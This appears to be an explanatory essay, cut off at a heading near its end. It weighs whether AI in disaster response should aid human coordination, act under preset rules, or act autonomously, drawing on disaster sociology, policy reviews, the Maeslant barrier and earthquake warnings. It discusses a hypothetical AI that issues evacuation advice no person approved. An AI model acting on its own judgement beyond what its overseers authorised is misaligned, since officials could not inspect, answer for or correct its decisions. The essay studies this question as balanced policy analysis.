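# Does disaster response show that AI should help people coordinate rather than act on its own?

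## How a disaster response works, and what an AI could do in it

Disaster response means warning people about a flood, fire, storm or earthquake, moving them out of its way and helping those it has reached. Emergency managers are trying out artificial intelligence (AI) in much of this work. People in the field disagree about whether AI should help people share information and coordinate while they keep the decisions, or act by itself when waiting for a person would take too long. The answer also bears on the wider claim that AI must act without human approval because humans are too slow.

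### Who does what

No single person runs the response to a large disaster. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains a common set of roles and terms, the National Incident Management System, so that agencies can work together at short notice even if they have never done so before. FEMA's basic course on it, *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, covers most of the roles needed in a disaster. Other countries use different titles for much the same jobs.

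Forecasters monitor the weather, rivers and sea to predict which hazards will strike and where. Siam, Lindell and Wang (2024), in *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions*, give the example of a tsunami that starts far from the coast. The National Tsunami Warning Center detects it, projects which communities it threatens and informs state and local emergency managers, who then decide what residents should do and warn them. Forecasters can also warn the public directly, but local government is normally responsible for telling people to leave their homes.

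People caught in a disaster report it to emergency call centres (911 in the United States, 112 in Europe). Call-takers find out where the caller is and what is wrong, and dispatchers send a crew. In a large disaster, these centres receive some of the earliest and most exact reports of what is happening, but the information is scattered across hundreds of calls.

At the scene, an incident commander sets the objectives and directs the crews. If several agencies or jurisdictions share responsibility, they can form a unified command and agree on one plan, while each keeps authority over its own people and equipment. Away from the scene, staff from fire, police, health, public works and other departments work together in an emergency operations centre, either in person or online. They collect and share information, find the resources the commander asks for and plan for the hours ahead. The centre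 mostly supports the commander, but sometimes it also gives policy direction.

Mayors, county commissioners, governors and other elected officials answer for the safety of their residents, but they do not usually direct crews. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019) explains that many of them give power to the incident commander through a written delegation of authority, which sets out priorities and limits. Many agencies require this document before the commander may take over. Delegation, which means giving someone the power to make decisions ahead of time, is therefore already routine in disaster response without AI. The official who can order an evacuation varies from place to place. In February 2017, engineers feared that a spillway at California's Oroville Dam would collapse. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) draws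 its account of the warnings from the sheriffs of the three counties downstream.

Neighbouring agencies lend help under mutual aid agreements. The main agreement between states is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all fifty states have joined and which settles in advance who pays and who is liable. A lender still has to consent to each request, and first checks whether it can manage without the crew or vehicle. FEMA tells responders not to turn up uninvited, because unrequested crews need supervision, get in the way of crews the commander requested and are hard to keep track of. These rules would limit any AI acting with one agency's authority, so a program that could commit a county's own fire engines would still need a neighbouring county's consent to use that county's engines.

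### Information and resources

Much of the work in an operations centre is handling information. The aim is situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a flood, a duty officer has situational awareness if she knows the river has risen two metres in an hour, the water will soon cut the only road out of a campsite, and the peak will arrive around four in the morning.

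A common operating picture is a current display of the incident shared by all the agencies involved, such as a map where police, fire crews and the county see the same closed roads and open shelters. Emergency managers often lack one. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) draws on exercises and earlier consultations with managers across the United States. It reports that poor situational awareness among agencies hinders response, and that managers want a live picture available to every state and local government.

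Message routing means getting a report, request or warning to the person who can use it. For example, a caller's report of water over a bridge has to reach whoever is planning the evacuation route, as well as the crew that goes to the caller. Resource matching means assigning crews, vehicles, supplies or volunteers to the needs they can meet. If a nursing home needs a boat that can carry stretchers, someone has to find the nearest free one. American agencies have already done some of the groundwork for matching by computer. They sort their resources into standard types by function and capacity, so someone who orders a type of boat from people they've never worked with knows what will arrive.

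### Three ways to send an evacuation alert

Suppose a river is rising at night above a small town, and the county can send an alert to every phone in the low-lying streets. An AI could take part in three different ways.

An AI could be a coordination aid, which gathers, sorts, passes on or matches information and needs but leaves the decision to act to a person. For example, it might combine river gauge readings, the forecast and emergency calls, find that they all indicate flooding on the same streets, draft an alert and wake the duty officer, who decides whether to send it.

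The county could instead set up automated authority, an arrangement in which people fix a rule in advance and a machine then commits the institution to action under that rule without further approval. For example, the county's commissioners might vote in spring that if the gauge at the bridge passes five metres, every phone in the low-lying streets gets an alert with wording they have already agreed. When the water passes five metres one night in July, a computer sends the alert without anyone approving it that night.

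Autonomous action goes further, because the machine uses its own judgement to choose what to do in circumstances no rule spelled out, and then does it. For example, the gauge might still be low while callers on a side creek with no gauge report cars afloat. An AI system might infer that a blockage upstream has given way, work out that the usual evacuation route is about to flood, and tell the people on two streets to walk uphill instead. Nobody would have decided beforehand whether to send such an alert, who should receive it, or what advice to give.

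The difference is who makes the decision and when. With a coordination aid, a person makes it on the night of the flood. Under automated authority, people set a general rule months earlier, so they can argue over the threshold and test it against past floods before anything depends on it. But the rule covers only what they thought of, so no warning goes out for the side creek. A machine acting autonomously might issue that warning, but nobody can inspect its decision in advance.

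A system can have the authority to act automatically without using AI. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies, does not count a fixed if-then rule as AI unless the system also learns or reasons. AI can still be part of the trigger, though. If the commissioners had tied the alert to a forecasting model's estimate of the chance of flooding, they would have set the threshold, but the model's estimate would have determined whether it was met.

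Engineers and lawyers usually describe human oversight of machines in terms of a loop, and SAPEA uses the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person chooses to act on the machine's recommendation. With a human on the loop, the machine acts within set limits while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine runs without routine supervision, though people can generally still switch it off.

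A coordination aid keeps a human in the loop by definition, but automated authority and autonomous action fit the labels less neatly. If the county's flood rule gave the duty officer two minutes to cancel each alert, she would be on the loop. Without those two minutes she would be out of the loop, even though the rule and the people who answer for it would be the same. An AI system that judged for itself could also have a supervisor with a cancel button. The loop labels describe only a person's role while the machine runs, so a county considering what to allow also needs to know who made the decision that the machine carries out.

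### Where the time goes

The argument for taking people out of the decision is mostly about speed, so it helps to divide the response into timed steps. *Sensing* is the time until a gauge, a forecaster or a caller detects the danger. *Passing on* is the time until that information reaches someone who can order an alert. *Authorising* is the time that person takes to decide. *Sending* is the time staff take to write the message and operate the alert system. *The public's response* is the time between the alert going out and people setting off.

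Researchers who study warnings divide the time in a similar way. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Emergency Planning Data*, a guide to the Corps' flood model, has planners enter separate delays for issuing a warning, for its spread and for people's reaction to it. In the guide's illustrative figures, officials take 15 to 30 minutes to verify the hazard and order an evacuation, and the alert takes another 40 minutes to reach half the population. Sorensen and Mileti also separated the time officials take to decide on a warning from the time they take to activate the system that distributes it, which earlier research had not done. An older figure for the delay in issuing a warning could therefore reflect a hesitant official, a slow alert system or both, so it is poor evidence for or against automating the official's decision.

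The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes that people almost always wait before acting on an alert. They look for confirmation, pack, call relatives, and round up children and pets. Many also don't receive the alert immediately. In a computer simulation of a fast-developing hazard by Siam and colleagues, official channels took 180 minutes to warn 92% of the residents at risk.

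A tool saves time only in the step it speeds up. In a hypothetical flood, the five steps of the response take 20, 40, 180, 10 and 50 minutes, or 300 minutes in all.

| Step | Minutes | Saved by halving the step | Saved by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 20 | 10 (3%) | 20 (7%) |
| Passing on | 40 | 20 (7%) | 40 (13%) |
| Authorising | 180 | 90 (30%) | 180 (60%) |
| Sending | 10 | 5 (2%) | 10 (3%) |
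| The public's response | 50 | 25 (8%) | 50 (17%) |

A message-routing tool that halved the time spent passing messages on would save 20 minutes, or 7% of the total. A rule that removed the wait for authorisation would save 180 minutes, or 60%. In general, if a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and a tool makes that step *s* times as fast, the total falls by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*s*). The saving can never exceed *p*, however fast the tool. Programmers call this Amdahl's law and use it to avoid wasting effort on parts of a program that take up little of its running time.

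A small percentage can still matter a great deal to the people in the low-lying streets, who need enough lead time (the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard). In the invented flood, the alert goes out after 250 minutes. If the water arrives after 280, people have 30 minutes to do something that takes 50. The routing tool would save 20 minutes, just enough to close that gap. Removing the wait for authorisation would give people three and a half hours of lead time, but it would also remove a chance for someone to notice that the gauge was broken.

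Sorensen and Mileti also point out that the stages can happen out of sequence. At Oroville, some residents left before any official warning. When a tsunami starts close to shore, there may be no time for an official warning, and people have to treat the shaking of the ground as their warning.

The steps also affect one another, which matters more for the argument about AI. An official who takes three hours to decide may be waiting for permission, afraid of a false alarm, or short of information. At Oroville, a lack of hazard maps, planning scenarios and ready-written messages helped slow the warnings. Better information could have shortened a delay like that without anyone giving up authority. Letting a duty officer decide alone could also have shortened it. A long wait at the authorising step therefore doesn't by itself show that a machine should have made the decision.

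Supporters of coordination aids and supporters of automated authority could agree on all of this and still disagree about what to build. If two of the invented figures were swapped, so that passing on took 180 minutes and authorising took 40, the routing tool would save 90 minutes and removing authorisation would save only 40. The dispute is largely about which step takes long in real disasters. Much of the evidence on that comes from after-action reviews, the official studies of what people did, when and why.

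## The case for AI that helps people coordinate

People who want AI to remain a coordination aid mostly think that disaster responses are delayed because information doesn't reach the people who need it. Somebody usually knows that a bridge is under water, for example, but works for a different organisation from the person planning the evacuation. Part of the case for this view comes from sociologists who studied disasters decades before anyone proposed using AI in them. The rest comes from recent work on what AI does well and what emergency managers want from it.

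### Coordination and command

Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli were sociologists at the Disaster Research Center, which began its field studies in 1963. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, Quarantelli (1994) argued against what he called the command-and-control model, which planners had borrowed from an idealised picture of the army. On this model, a disaster makes the public panic and leaves local organisations unable to function, so planners need to set up a strong central authority to take over.

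Field researchers found that survivors did most of the first search and rescue, people kept up their family and work duties as far as they could, and most organisations ran about as well as on an ordinary day. Disasters also drew a great many organisations. Researchers counted 346 at the scene of a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990. Each organisation has its own lines of authority and has to act at the same time as the others, so Quarantelli thought it impossible to run them all from one centre. "The problem is one of coordination, not control," he wrote. Dynes, whose work he drew on, wanted planners to assume continuity, coordination and cooperation instead of chaos.

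Quarantelli made an exception for catastrophes, in which the army might be the only national institution still working. He also acknowledged that most of the research came from developed countries.

Quarantelli also thought planners overrated speed. Firefighters normally race to a fire, but if an unidentified chemical is burning, they should hold back until someone has identified it. Ambulance crews who rush every casualty to hospital, as they would after a car crash, can overwhelm the emergency room. He thought getting valid information mattered much more than acting at once. That is good advice for a chemical spill, but it works less well when a river is rising at night, because every minute an official spends checking leaves residents less time to act.

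An older report, *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1976), has some of the most useful detail. It draws on the centre's field studies, including 145 of how organisations responded to natural and technological disasters. The centre's researchers interviewed officials for about two hours each, usually taking them step by step through what they had done, and sometimes placed observers in operations centres. The report combines the results with other published work into a long list of propositions about how organisations behave under stress.

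According to these propositions, decisions speed up in a crisis. Staff at lower levels make more of the decisions, consult one another less and commit their organisation's resources on their own. Information spreads much less well, and what an organisation learns from its own reconnaissance tends to stay inside it. People make vague requests for resources without knowing what others have already requested. The earliest messages tend to understate the disaster, while fragmentary and repeated messages from many sources tend to exaggerate it.

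This is close to a specification for a coordination aid. A shared list of requests, for example, would show a dispatcher that three people had asked for the same boat. Dynes and Quarantelli also noted that people who lack information but expect it soon tend to hesitate, which lengthens the authorising step. But their propositions give only the direction of each effect, other things being equal, and not how many minutes better information would save. They also describe organisations that worked by radio and telephone.

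### What AI does well in a crisis

The fullest recent statement of the case is an evidence review by SAPEA, which the European Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre requested. Eight researchers, chaired by Tina Comes of the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft, wrote it in under six months. They ran a targeted search of academic papers and official reports, and did not evaluate individual products.

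Researchers have found that AI performs best on well-defined tasks with plenty of data, particularly for hazards that recur in similar settings, such as floods and wildfires. It can map damage from satellite images, sort social media posts and find patterns in sensor readings far faster than people can. AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones, including at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. But performance on one task or in one place may not carry over to another. A flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different terrain and gauges. Satellite images can show how far the water has spread, but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

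SAPEA advised using means other than AI in four cases: moral decisions that involve trade-offs, problems that depend on local knowledge nobody can put into data, crises with no precedent to train on, and work that depends on trust and human connection, such as keeping governments cooperating when their interests conflict.

The review also cites the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that giving machines more autonomy can reduce overall performance if nobody has designed for the dependence between them and everyone else. Older schemes for dividing work between people and machines assume one operator in a stable setting, like a pilot with an autopilot, but in a disaster many people and machines depend on one another's actions. Suppose a program reroutes the evacuation buses by itself. Even if the new route is better, the police and shelter staff may lose some situational awareness.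 The police may still be clearing the old road, and staff at the shelter it leads to may be waiting for people who won't arrive.

If the police and the shelter could see what the program was doing and redirect it, much of the problem would go away. SAPEA recommends designing systems that allow this, so the argument applies only to autonomy that other people can't see or steer. A human official who rerouted the buses without telling anyone would cause the same confusion.

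The review does not prove that people should keep control of decisions. Its preface lists "AI must support humans" among the positions its authors chose at the outset. They looked for research on how much control people should keep over different crisis tasks and found none. Their advice is based instead on ethics, studies of AI in other fields and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Those may be good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they don't show that doing so improves disaster response.

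### What emergency managers want and what they can buy

In the United States, the Markle Foundation has paid for two studies of AI in emergency management, one on what practitioners want and the other on what companies sell. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, ran the first through workshops and interviews between December 2025 and March 2026. It asked emergency managers about their priorities and difficulties, then asked experts from several sectors whether AI could help.

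*AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (Markle Foundation, 2026) summarises both studies. Participants in Aspen Digital's workshops proposed 40 uses for AI. They most often prioritised those for situational awareness, such as combining reports and analysing aerial images. They prioritised planning half as often, and everything else less often than that. They also named situational awareness as the hardest part of their work. Their worries included inaccurate output, privacy, overreliance and losing the judgement their job depends on.

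These preferences come from people who know the work and are a good guide to where staff are overloaded and which tools they might adopt, but they aren't evidence that the tools help. The numbers are also small, with no use attracting more than about a dozen organisations. And because the organisers asked how AI could "augment" emergency management, participants had little reason to propose that AI make decisions in people's place. Still, a few of the 40 uses come close to giving AI authority over decisions, including identifying triggers for action from plans or hazards and automating parts of the emergency alert process.

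According to the Markle Foundation, participants described colleagues who use AI chatbots at work through personal accounts and enter only public information, because their agency hasn't made clear what it allows.

The study of supply came from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) divided the field into 45 areas of work and searched for products that could support each one. They used language models, company databases, web searches, lists of conference exhibitors and recommendations. They found 1,892 candidates, and had 1,179 products from 717 companies after removing duplicates and products outside the study's scope. About half were designed for emergency management or had a documented use in it, while more than 40% were general-purpose products.

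Just over half of the products support the response to a disaster, and every area of work has at least nine products. But Jensen and colleagues found that products for coordinating several organisations were consistently scarce. If the sociologists are right, this coordination matters most, so the size of the market is weak evidence that agencies can buy the tools this view recommends. The count also doesn't measure how well the products work. The researchers relied on public information, mostly from the web, and did not observe which products agencies use or how those products perform. Trials of particular tools are better evidence of performance.

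Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster may cut. Relying on a system that a disaster can disable is an old danger. *The Computer Based Information/Communication Revolution* (Quarantelli, 1997) describes an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant that disabled its advanced monitoring system. The plant had no other way to check on the phosgene and chlorine stored nearby, and it took hours to establish how great the threat was, while thousands of people left their homes on a rainy night.

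The case for leaving decisions with people rests on four arguments: knowledge is spread across many organisations, every disaster is partly new, choices in a disaster set some people's interests against others', and someone has to answer for them.

### Many organisations each hold part of the knowledge

In a flood, forecasters have the gauge readings, the emergency call centre has the callers' reports, and a nursing home's staff know which residents can't walk. None of them could plan the evacuation alone. A program that put all three kinds of information on one screen would help. Someone might ask why the program shouldn't also make the plan, since it would have more information than anyone else.

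The sociologists' case against central command also applies to a single central AI. Lack of knowledge was only one reason to doubt that a command centre could run a disaster response. Another was that the organisations involved have their own authority, which they keep even when they pool their information. If one AI tried to direct every agency, a neighbouring county could still refuse to lend it fire engines. Dynes and Quarantelli also warned that centralising authority under stress can lead to conflicts over who holds it.

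The objection is much weaker against a machine that acts only within one agency's powers. A county could let a program close county roads, and a nearby hospital could use another to call in extra staff. Decisions would then be as dispersed as they are now. They might also be as badly coordinated, because the same report found that the parts of an organisation work together less well when decisions are spread out. Scattered knowledge is therefore a strong reason to share information, whether people or machines make the decisions.

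It's less clear that software will get organisations to share. According to one of the 1976 propositions, poor communication under stress is due to sociological factors rather than technology. Quarantelli later gave the example of agencies that often asked for more radios after disasters, when their real problems were that they didn't know what to ask and that information was incomplete or went to the wrong place. As Hurricane Felix approached the American east coast, one state's operations centre invited Nicole Dash, a researcher who knew digital mapping, to help. Over two days there, she found that the staff had mapping software and some federal data, but had no plan for using them and didn't know what they contained.

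Quarantelli also expected computers to give staff more information than they could handle. He thought that artificial intelligence might help interpret it but could not provide "ultimate answers". In an article based on the same work, he predicted that the new technology would make communication and coordination between organisations harder. His point about overload has dated, because a language model can now reduce hundreds of incident reports to a page, which the software of 1997 could not do. But a better summary of other organisations' reports won't solve the problem of a police department that keeps its reconnaissance to itself.

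### Every disaster is partly new

Dynes and Aguirre (1976) observed in *Organizational Adaptation to Crises* that crises force organisations to rework their standard procedures or invent new ones. An AI system trained on past disasters may have little to guide it when this happens. Climate change makes this worse by altering the patterns in the data, and according to SAPEA's review, models can be overconfident just when conditions have moved away from those they trained on. SAPEA also says that AI cannot redefine the problem when the first approach has failed, as people can.

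This argument depends more than the other three on what AI can currently do, so it's the most likely to go out of date. SAPEA already qualified it in December 2025 by reporting progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones. SAPEA had found few studies of language models in crises and relied on general research about them from 2025 and earlier. Developers have released much stronger models since then. Anyone who uses the argument now needs to test current systems on unfamiliar disasters, because the weaknesses of older systems are little evidence of how current ones would perform.

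AI should also be compared with the person who would otherwise decide. Most officials have experienced very few disasters, and Quarantelli warned that they tend to mistake the peculiarities of one event for general rules. People criticise machine learning for much the same fault. Quarantelli did not think every disaster was unique, however. He pointed out that doctors recognise symptoms and apply standard treatments even though patients differ.

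One version of the argument about testing is likely to last longer. Forecasters can check a rainfall model against thousands of ordinary days, but there are few or no past cases to check against for an unprecedented disaster. Even if a machine's judgement would be sound in such a disaster, it's hard to know that in advance. The same is true of an official's judgement, so this is a reason for caution about both.

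Novelty is also a stronger argument against automated authority than against autonomous action, because a fixed rule can't cover the side creek that nobody thought of. If AI does become good at handling unfamiliar situations, an argument that people now make for coordination aids will become an argument for letting machines act on their own judgement.

### Choices set some people's interests against others'

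Suppose a nursing home and a flooded street of family houses both need the only boat that can carry stretchers. Better data on the water and the number of people would help decide where to send it first, but someone would still have to weigh one group's risk against the other's. SAPEA argues that AI shouldn't settle choices like this, because the values involved are hard to formalize and a machine can't take part in the democratic argument by which people settle their differences. It also doubts that a machine has any mandate to make such choices.

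Choices about values can look purely technical. The review describes a study in which Savelberg and colleagues used the same data to rank Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability in two ways. One ranking came from INFORM, an index that uses theory to choose and combine indicators. The other came from a statistical method that derives the relationships from the data. Many of the most vulnerable communes on one list were among the least vulnerable on the other. An aid agency would therefore help different people depending on which list it adopted, and it might not notice that it had made a choice about values.

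This is a good reason for people to make the trade-offs, but not necessarily during the disaster. When county commissioners set the water level that triggers an automatic alert, they weigh false alarms against missed floods, and they can do so at a public meeting with the affected residents. A duty officer alone at three in the morning can't consult anyone about values.

People under pressure don't always choose well, either. Quarantelli reported that research by the Disaster Research Center consistently found a strong tendency for less seriously injured people to be treated first, which presumably no hospital would adopt as a policy. And many decisions in a disaster involve no painful trade-off. If water is already entering the houses on a street, few people would object to waking everyone who lives there.

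### Someone has to answer for the decision

Voters can remove a mayor who ordered an evacuation too late, and an inquiry can ask the mayor why, but neither can do much to hold a program accountable. The Markle Foundation reports that participants in Aspen Digital's workshops wanted accountability to stay central to any use of AI. AI that helps people coordinate seems to preserve accountability by leaving a person to approve each action.

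Human approval is a useful check only if the person can judge what they are approving. SAPEA likewise says that a human in the loop has control only if they can understand and question the machine's advice. An officer who has two minutes to approve a recommendation drawn from four hundred emergency calls is accountable mainly in a formal sense. SAPEA adds that analysts who rely too heavily on language models may gradually lose their own skill and awareness of the situation. They may also lose practice at making hard moral choices if those routinely go through a model. A county that buys only coordination aids runs this risk too.

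Organisations also tolerate many actions that nobody approved beforehand. Dynes and Quarantelli found that staff in a crisis often commit resources first and their organisations legitimise the decision afterwards. An incident commander with written authority from the mayor makes many decisions that the mayor hears about later, but the mayor is still accountable for delegating that authority.

County commissioners could answer for an automatic flood alert because they chose the wording and the water level that triggers it, and could explain both to an inquiry. It would be harder for them to answer for an AI system that decided on its own to tell residents of two streets to walk uphill. They could defend their decision to buy the system and switch it on, but no person would have chosen that advice, and the commissioners might not be able to find out why the system gave it.

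## The case for automating the authority to act

People who favour automated authority think that a rule fixed in advance is easier to answer for, and that it works faster and more reliably than an official whom someone has to find, brief and persuade in the middle of the night.

In the hypothetical flood, authorisation took three hours. The bus drivers, shelter staff and police could all have had the same map and still not have moved, because none of them had the power to order an evacuation. Better information might help the official decide sooner, but it doesn't let anyone else start. Sending the alert automatically when the river passes five metres removes the wait for authorisation.

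A publicly known threshold also lets organisations predict what will happen. If the bus company knows that the alert goes out at five metres, it can call in drivers at four and a half, and the nursing home can start getting residents ready. Without the rule, each of them has to guess what an official will decide and when. Automating authority is therefore itself a way to coordinate, and it requires less of the organisations than a common operating picture does. Dynes and Quarantelli found that organisations under stress tend to keep what they learn to themselves, but organisations that follow the same gauge can coordinate their actions even then.

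A county could get some of this without a machine by letting a duty officer send the alert on her own authority. But she may be busy with another emergency, or wait for one more reading because she fears a false alarm, and the bus company can't predict what she will do. Some institutions already use a rule instead of an officer's judgment, including aid agencies that release disaster funds when a forecast passes an agreed level. A Dutch storm barrier and earthquake warning systems show how such rules work and how they fail.

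### A barrier that closes itself

Rotterdam's port lies on a channel open to the North Sea, and large parts of the city are below sea level. The Maeslant barrier, in use since 1997, shuts the channel in a severe storm with two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high. It protects about two million people, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), an engineering thesis on the barrier's reliability.

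*Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, explains that it closes automatically if the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres above datum at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, a city further inland. The datum is roughly the average level of the North Sea.

A computer system called BOS (the Dutch initials stand for "decision and support system") applies the rule. It collects readings from weather and water stations and runs a flood simulation to forecast water levels at the two cities. It calls in the operational team at 2.6 metres and starts the closing procedure if it forecasts 3.0 metres, according to *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in the Dutch water magazine H2O.

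BOS also works out when to close the gates. If the Rhine's flow is below 6,000 cubic metres a second, they can close once the sea has passed two metres. At higher flows, river water could build up behind the closed gates and threaten the dikes inland, so BOS times the closure for slack tide, the brief moment when the current turns. It then sends commands one at a time to a second computer that runs the machinery, and waits for confirmation that each one is complete. Water fills the docks where the gates rest, and the gates float. Motors then push them into the channel, where they take on water and sink to the bottom.

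BOS can also proceed when people don't answer. Before it floods the docks, it sends a message to the harbour control centre. If the centre doesn't confirm within a set time, BOS raises a warning and carries on. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues describe rebuilding part of the rules as a mathematical model. They first assumed that BOS had to wait for the confirmation, but experts on the system corrected them.

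The designers did not give the decision to an official because they judged that a person would not be reliable enough. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999) explain in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* that the barrier had to be as reliable as a dike, and that the standard for dikes was one flood in 10,000 years. The designers' analysis put a person's chance of failing at a complex task, such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it, at one in a thousand. They required BOS to have a chance of less than one in 10,000 of failing to close the barrier when necessary.

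They set an even stricter limit of one in 100,000 for failing to reopen the gates, because river water piling up behind them could destroy the whole structure. A needless closure would cost millions of guilders in delayed shipping and could cause a flood from the river side. The programmers wrote 20,000 lines of specification in mathematical notation and 450,000 lines of code to meet these targets, although they didn't fully prove any of the code correct.

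### The closure of December 2023

The barrier closed when Storm Pia reached the Dutch coast on 21 December 2023. It had closed for storms in November 2007 and January 2018, but according to *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on Pia (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), this was its first automatic closure at the normal threshold. The report includes a timeline by the leader of the closing operation.

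| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS paged the operational team |
| About 03:00 | The team was in place, and BOS expected to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port received an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port received a request to stop shipping, with two hours to do it |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turned red |
| 20:10 | The gates moved out into the channel |
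| About 21:30 | Both gates were resting on the bottom |
| 22 December, about 04:00 | The gates were afloat again |
| About 05:00 | Ships could pass |

The sea peaked at 3.13 metres at Hook of Holland, near the barrier, while the water at Rotterdam, behind the gates, rose no higher than 2.44 metres.

This was a success for automated authority because the closure was dependable and followed a timetable. The gates moved at exactly the time BOS had given in the early hours, and the port had eight hours' notice. Automation was not needed to save time, since BOS called the team 19 hours before the gates moved and an official could have approved the closure at any point that day.

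The rule may also have prevented an argument. That morning's official forecast, which is separate from BOS's own, put the peak at Rotterdam at exactly 3.0 metres. An official with a forecast right at the threshold, and a busy port to shut four days before Christmas, could reasonably have hesitated. But a rule that depends on a forecast can lead to the wrong decision if the forecast is wrong. The official forecasts for the main stations along the coast turned out to be anything from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high.

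The operational team is still on the loop, watching the closure and able to take over by hand if BOS breaks down or seems about to make a wrong decision. The team did not need to step in during Pia.

This human backup is more important than the designers' argument suggests. Dutch law requires the whole barrier to have no more than a one in 100 chance of failing to close. Waasdorp found that Rijkswaterstaat assumes in its reliability analysis that staff will rescue some closures that would otherwise fail. In the part covering the machinery, the most likely cause of failure is the software that steers the dock doors, and that software's reliability was estimated with an outdated method. Waasdorp also examined three factors that the analysis omits or oversimplifies, such as ageing parts, and concluded that they could make the true chance of failure anywhere from half to ten times the official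 estimate.

The designers kept people out of the decision because they considered them unreliable, but the barrier now depends on people to make up for faults in its machinery. The team gets little practice, because the barrier closes once a year for a test and rarely for a storm. The error rate the designers used, one in a thousand, was a general figure for people doing complex tasks, and nobody had measured it in flood officials. Even if it's right, an official's mistakes would account for only a tenth of the one-in-100 allowance for failure. The case for leaving people out was stronger for the barrier the designers specified than for the one Rijkswaterstaat operates.

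### Warnings that last seconds

Speed is a much better reason for automation in an earthquake. An earthquake sends out fast waves that usually do little damage, followed by slower ones that shake the ground hard. Warning systems detect an earthquake after it has begun, rather than predicting it. Sensors near the source pick up the fast waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's size and position, and an alert travels over the phone network faster than either kind of wave.

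An earthquake's damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach someone 100 kilometres away. If the alert goes out 8 seconds after the earthquake starts, that person has about 20 seconds to get under a table. Someone 20 kilometres away feels the shaking after 6 seconds, before the alert. If an official took just 30 seconds to approve the alert, it would go out after 38 seconds. By then the damaging waves would have travelled 133 kilometres, and the people who most needed the warning would already have felt them.

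The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, an earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. It uses dedicated seismometers, and its alert thresholds are public. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake app warns people if the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5 and they can expect at least weak shaking. The emergency message that phones receive without an app requires a magnitude of at least 5.0 and at least light shaking, which is one grade stronger than weak.

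Google's system detects earthquakes with Android phones instead of seismometers. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how a phone that is lying still can detect an earthquake's first waves with the same motion sensor it uses to rotate its display. The phone sends a signal and a rough location to Google's servers, which compare reports from many phones before they send an alert. The first alert went out 18.3 seconds after the start of an earthquake in the Philippines in November 2023, 15.6 seconds into one in Nepal the same month, and 8.0 seconds into a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025.

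The Turkish earthquake has the most detailed figures. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people. Half of those in areas of weak shaking had at least 56 seconds' warning. People who felt moderate to strong shaking had from a few seconds to 20 seconds, because they were closer to the source. The study reports a precision of 99%, meaning that about one alert in a hundred was wrong, and 90% true positives, which suggests that about a tenth of the people who should have been warned weren't.

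Those figures come from the system's developers and describe one earthquake that it handled well. It did much worse in February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in Turkey and Syria. The system badly underestimated the magnitude and sent its loudest alert to only a few hundred phones, although about ten million people were close enough to need it. Google has since improved the software, and the typical error in its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

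*Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google extended the system from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026, and that it has sent over a billion alerts since 2021. Venezuela had no national warning system when two deadly earthquakes struck in June 2026 (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*), but Android phones there sounded alerts. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on the system, describes videos in which the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after the alert. The videos are good evidence that some people had time to get outside, but they don't show how many people had no warning, because people whose phones stayed silent had no alert to film.

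Japan has had a nationwide public earthquake warning system since 2007. If the Japan Meteorological Agency's computers estimate that the shaking somewhere will be strong enough to make many people want to hold on to something stable, they send a warning to every district likely to feel a substantial jolt.

Japanese railways automate the response as well. When seismometers along the coast and the track detect shaking above a set level, they cut the power to the bullet trains, which brake automatically. This happened in the March 2011 earthquake, and none of the bullet trains carrying passengers derailed. In California, BART, the rail network around San Francisco Bay, slows its trains when it receives a ShakeAlert signal. Unlike phone alerts, which leave people to decide whether to take cover, these systems brake the train without needing the driver's agreement.

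### Where earthquake alerts go wrong

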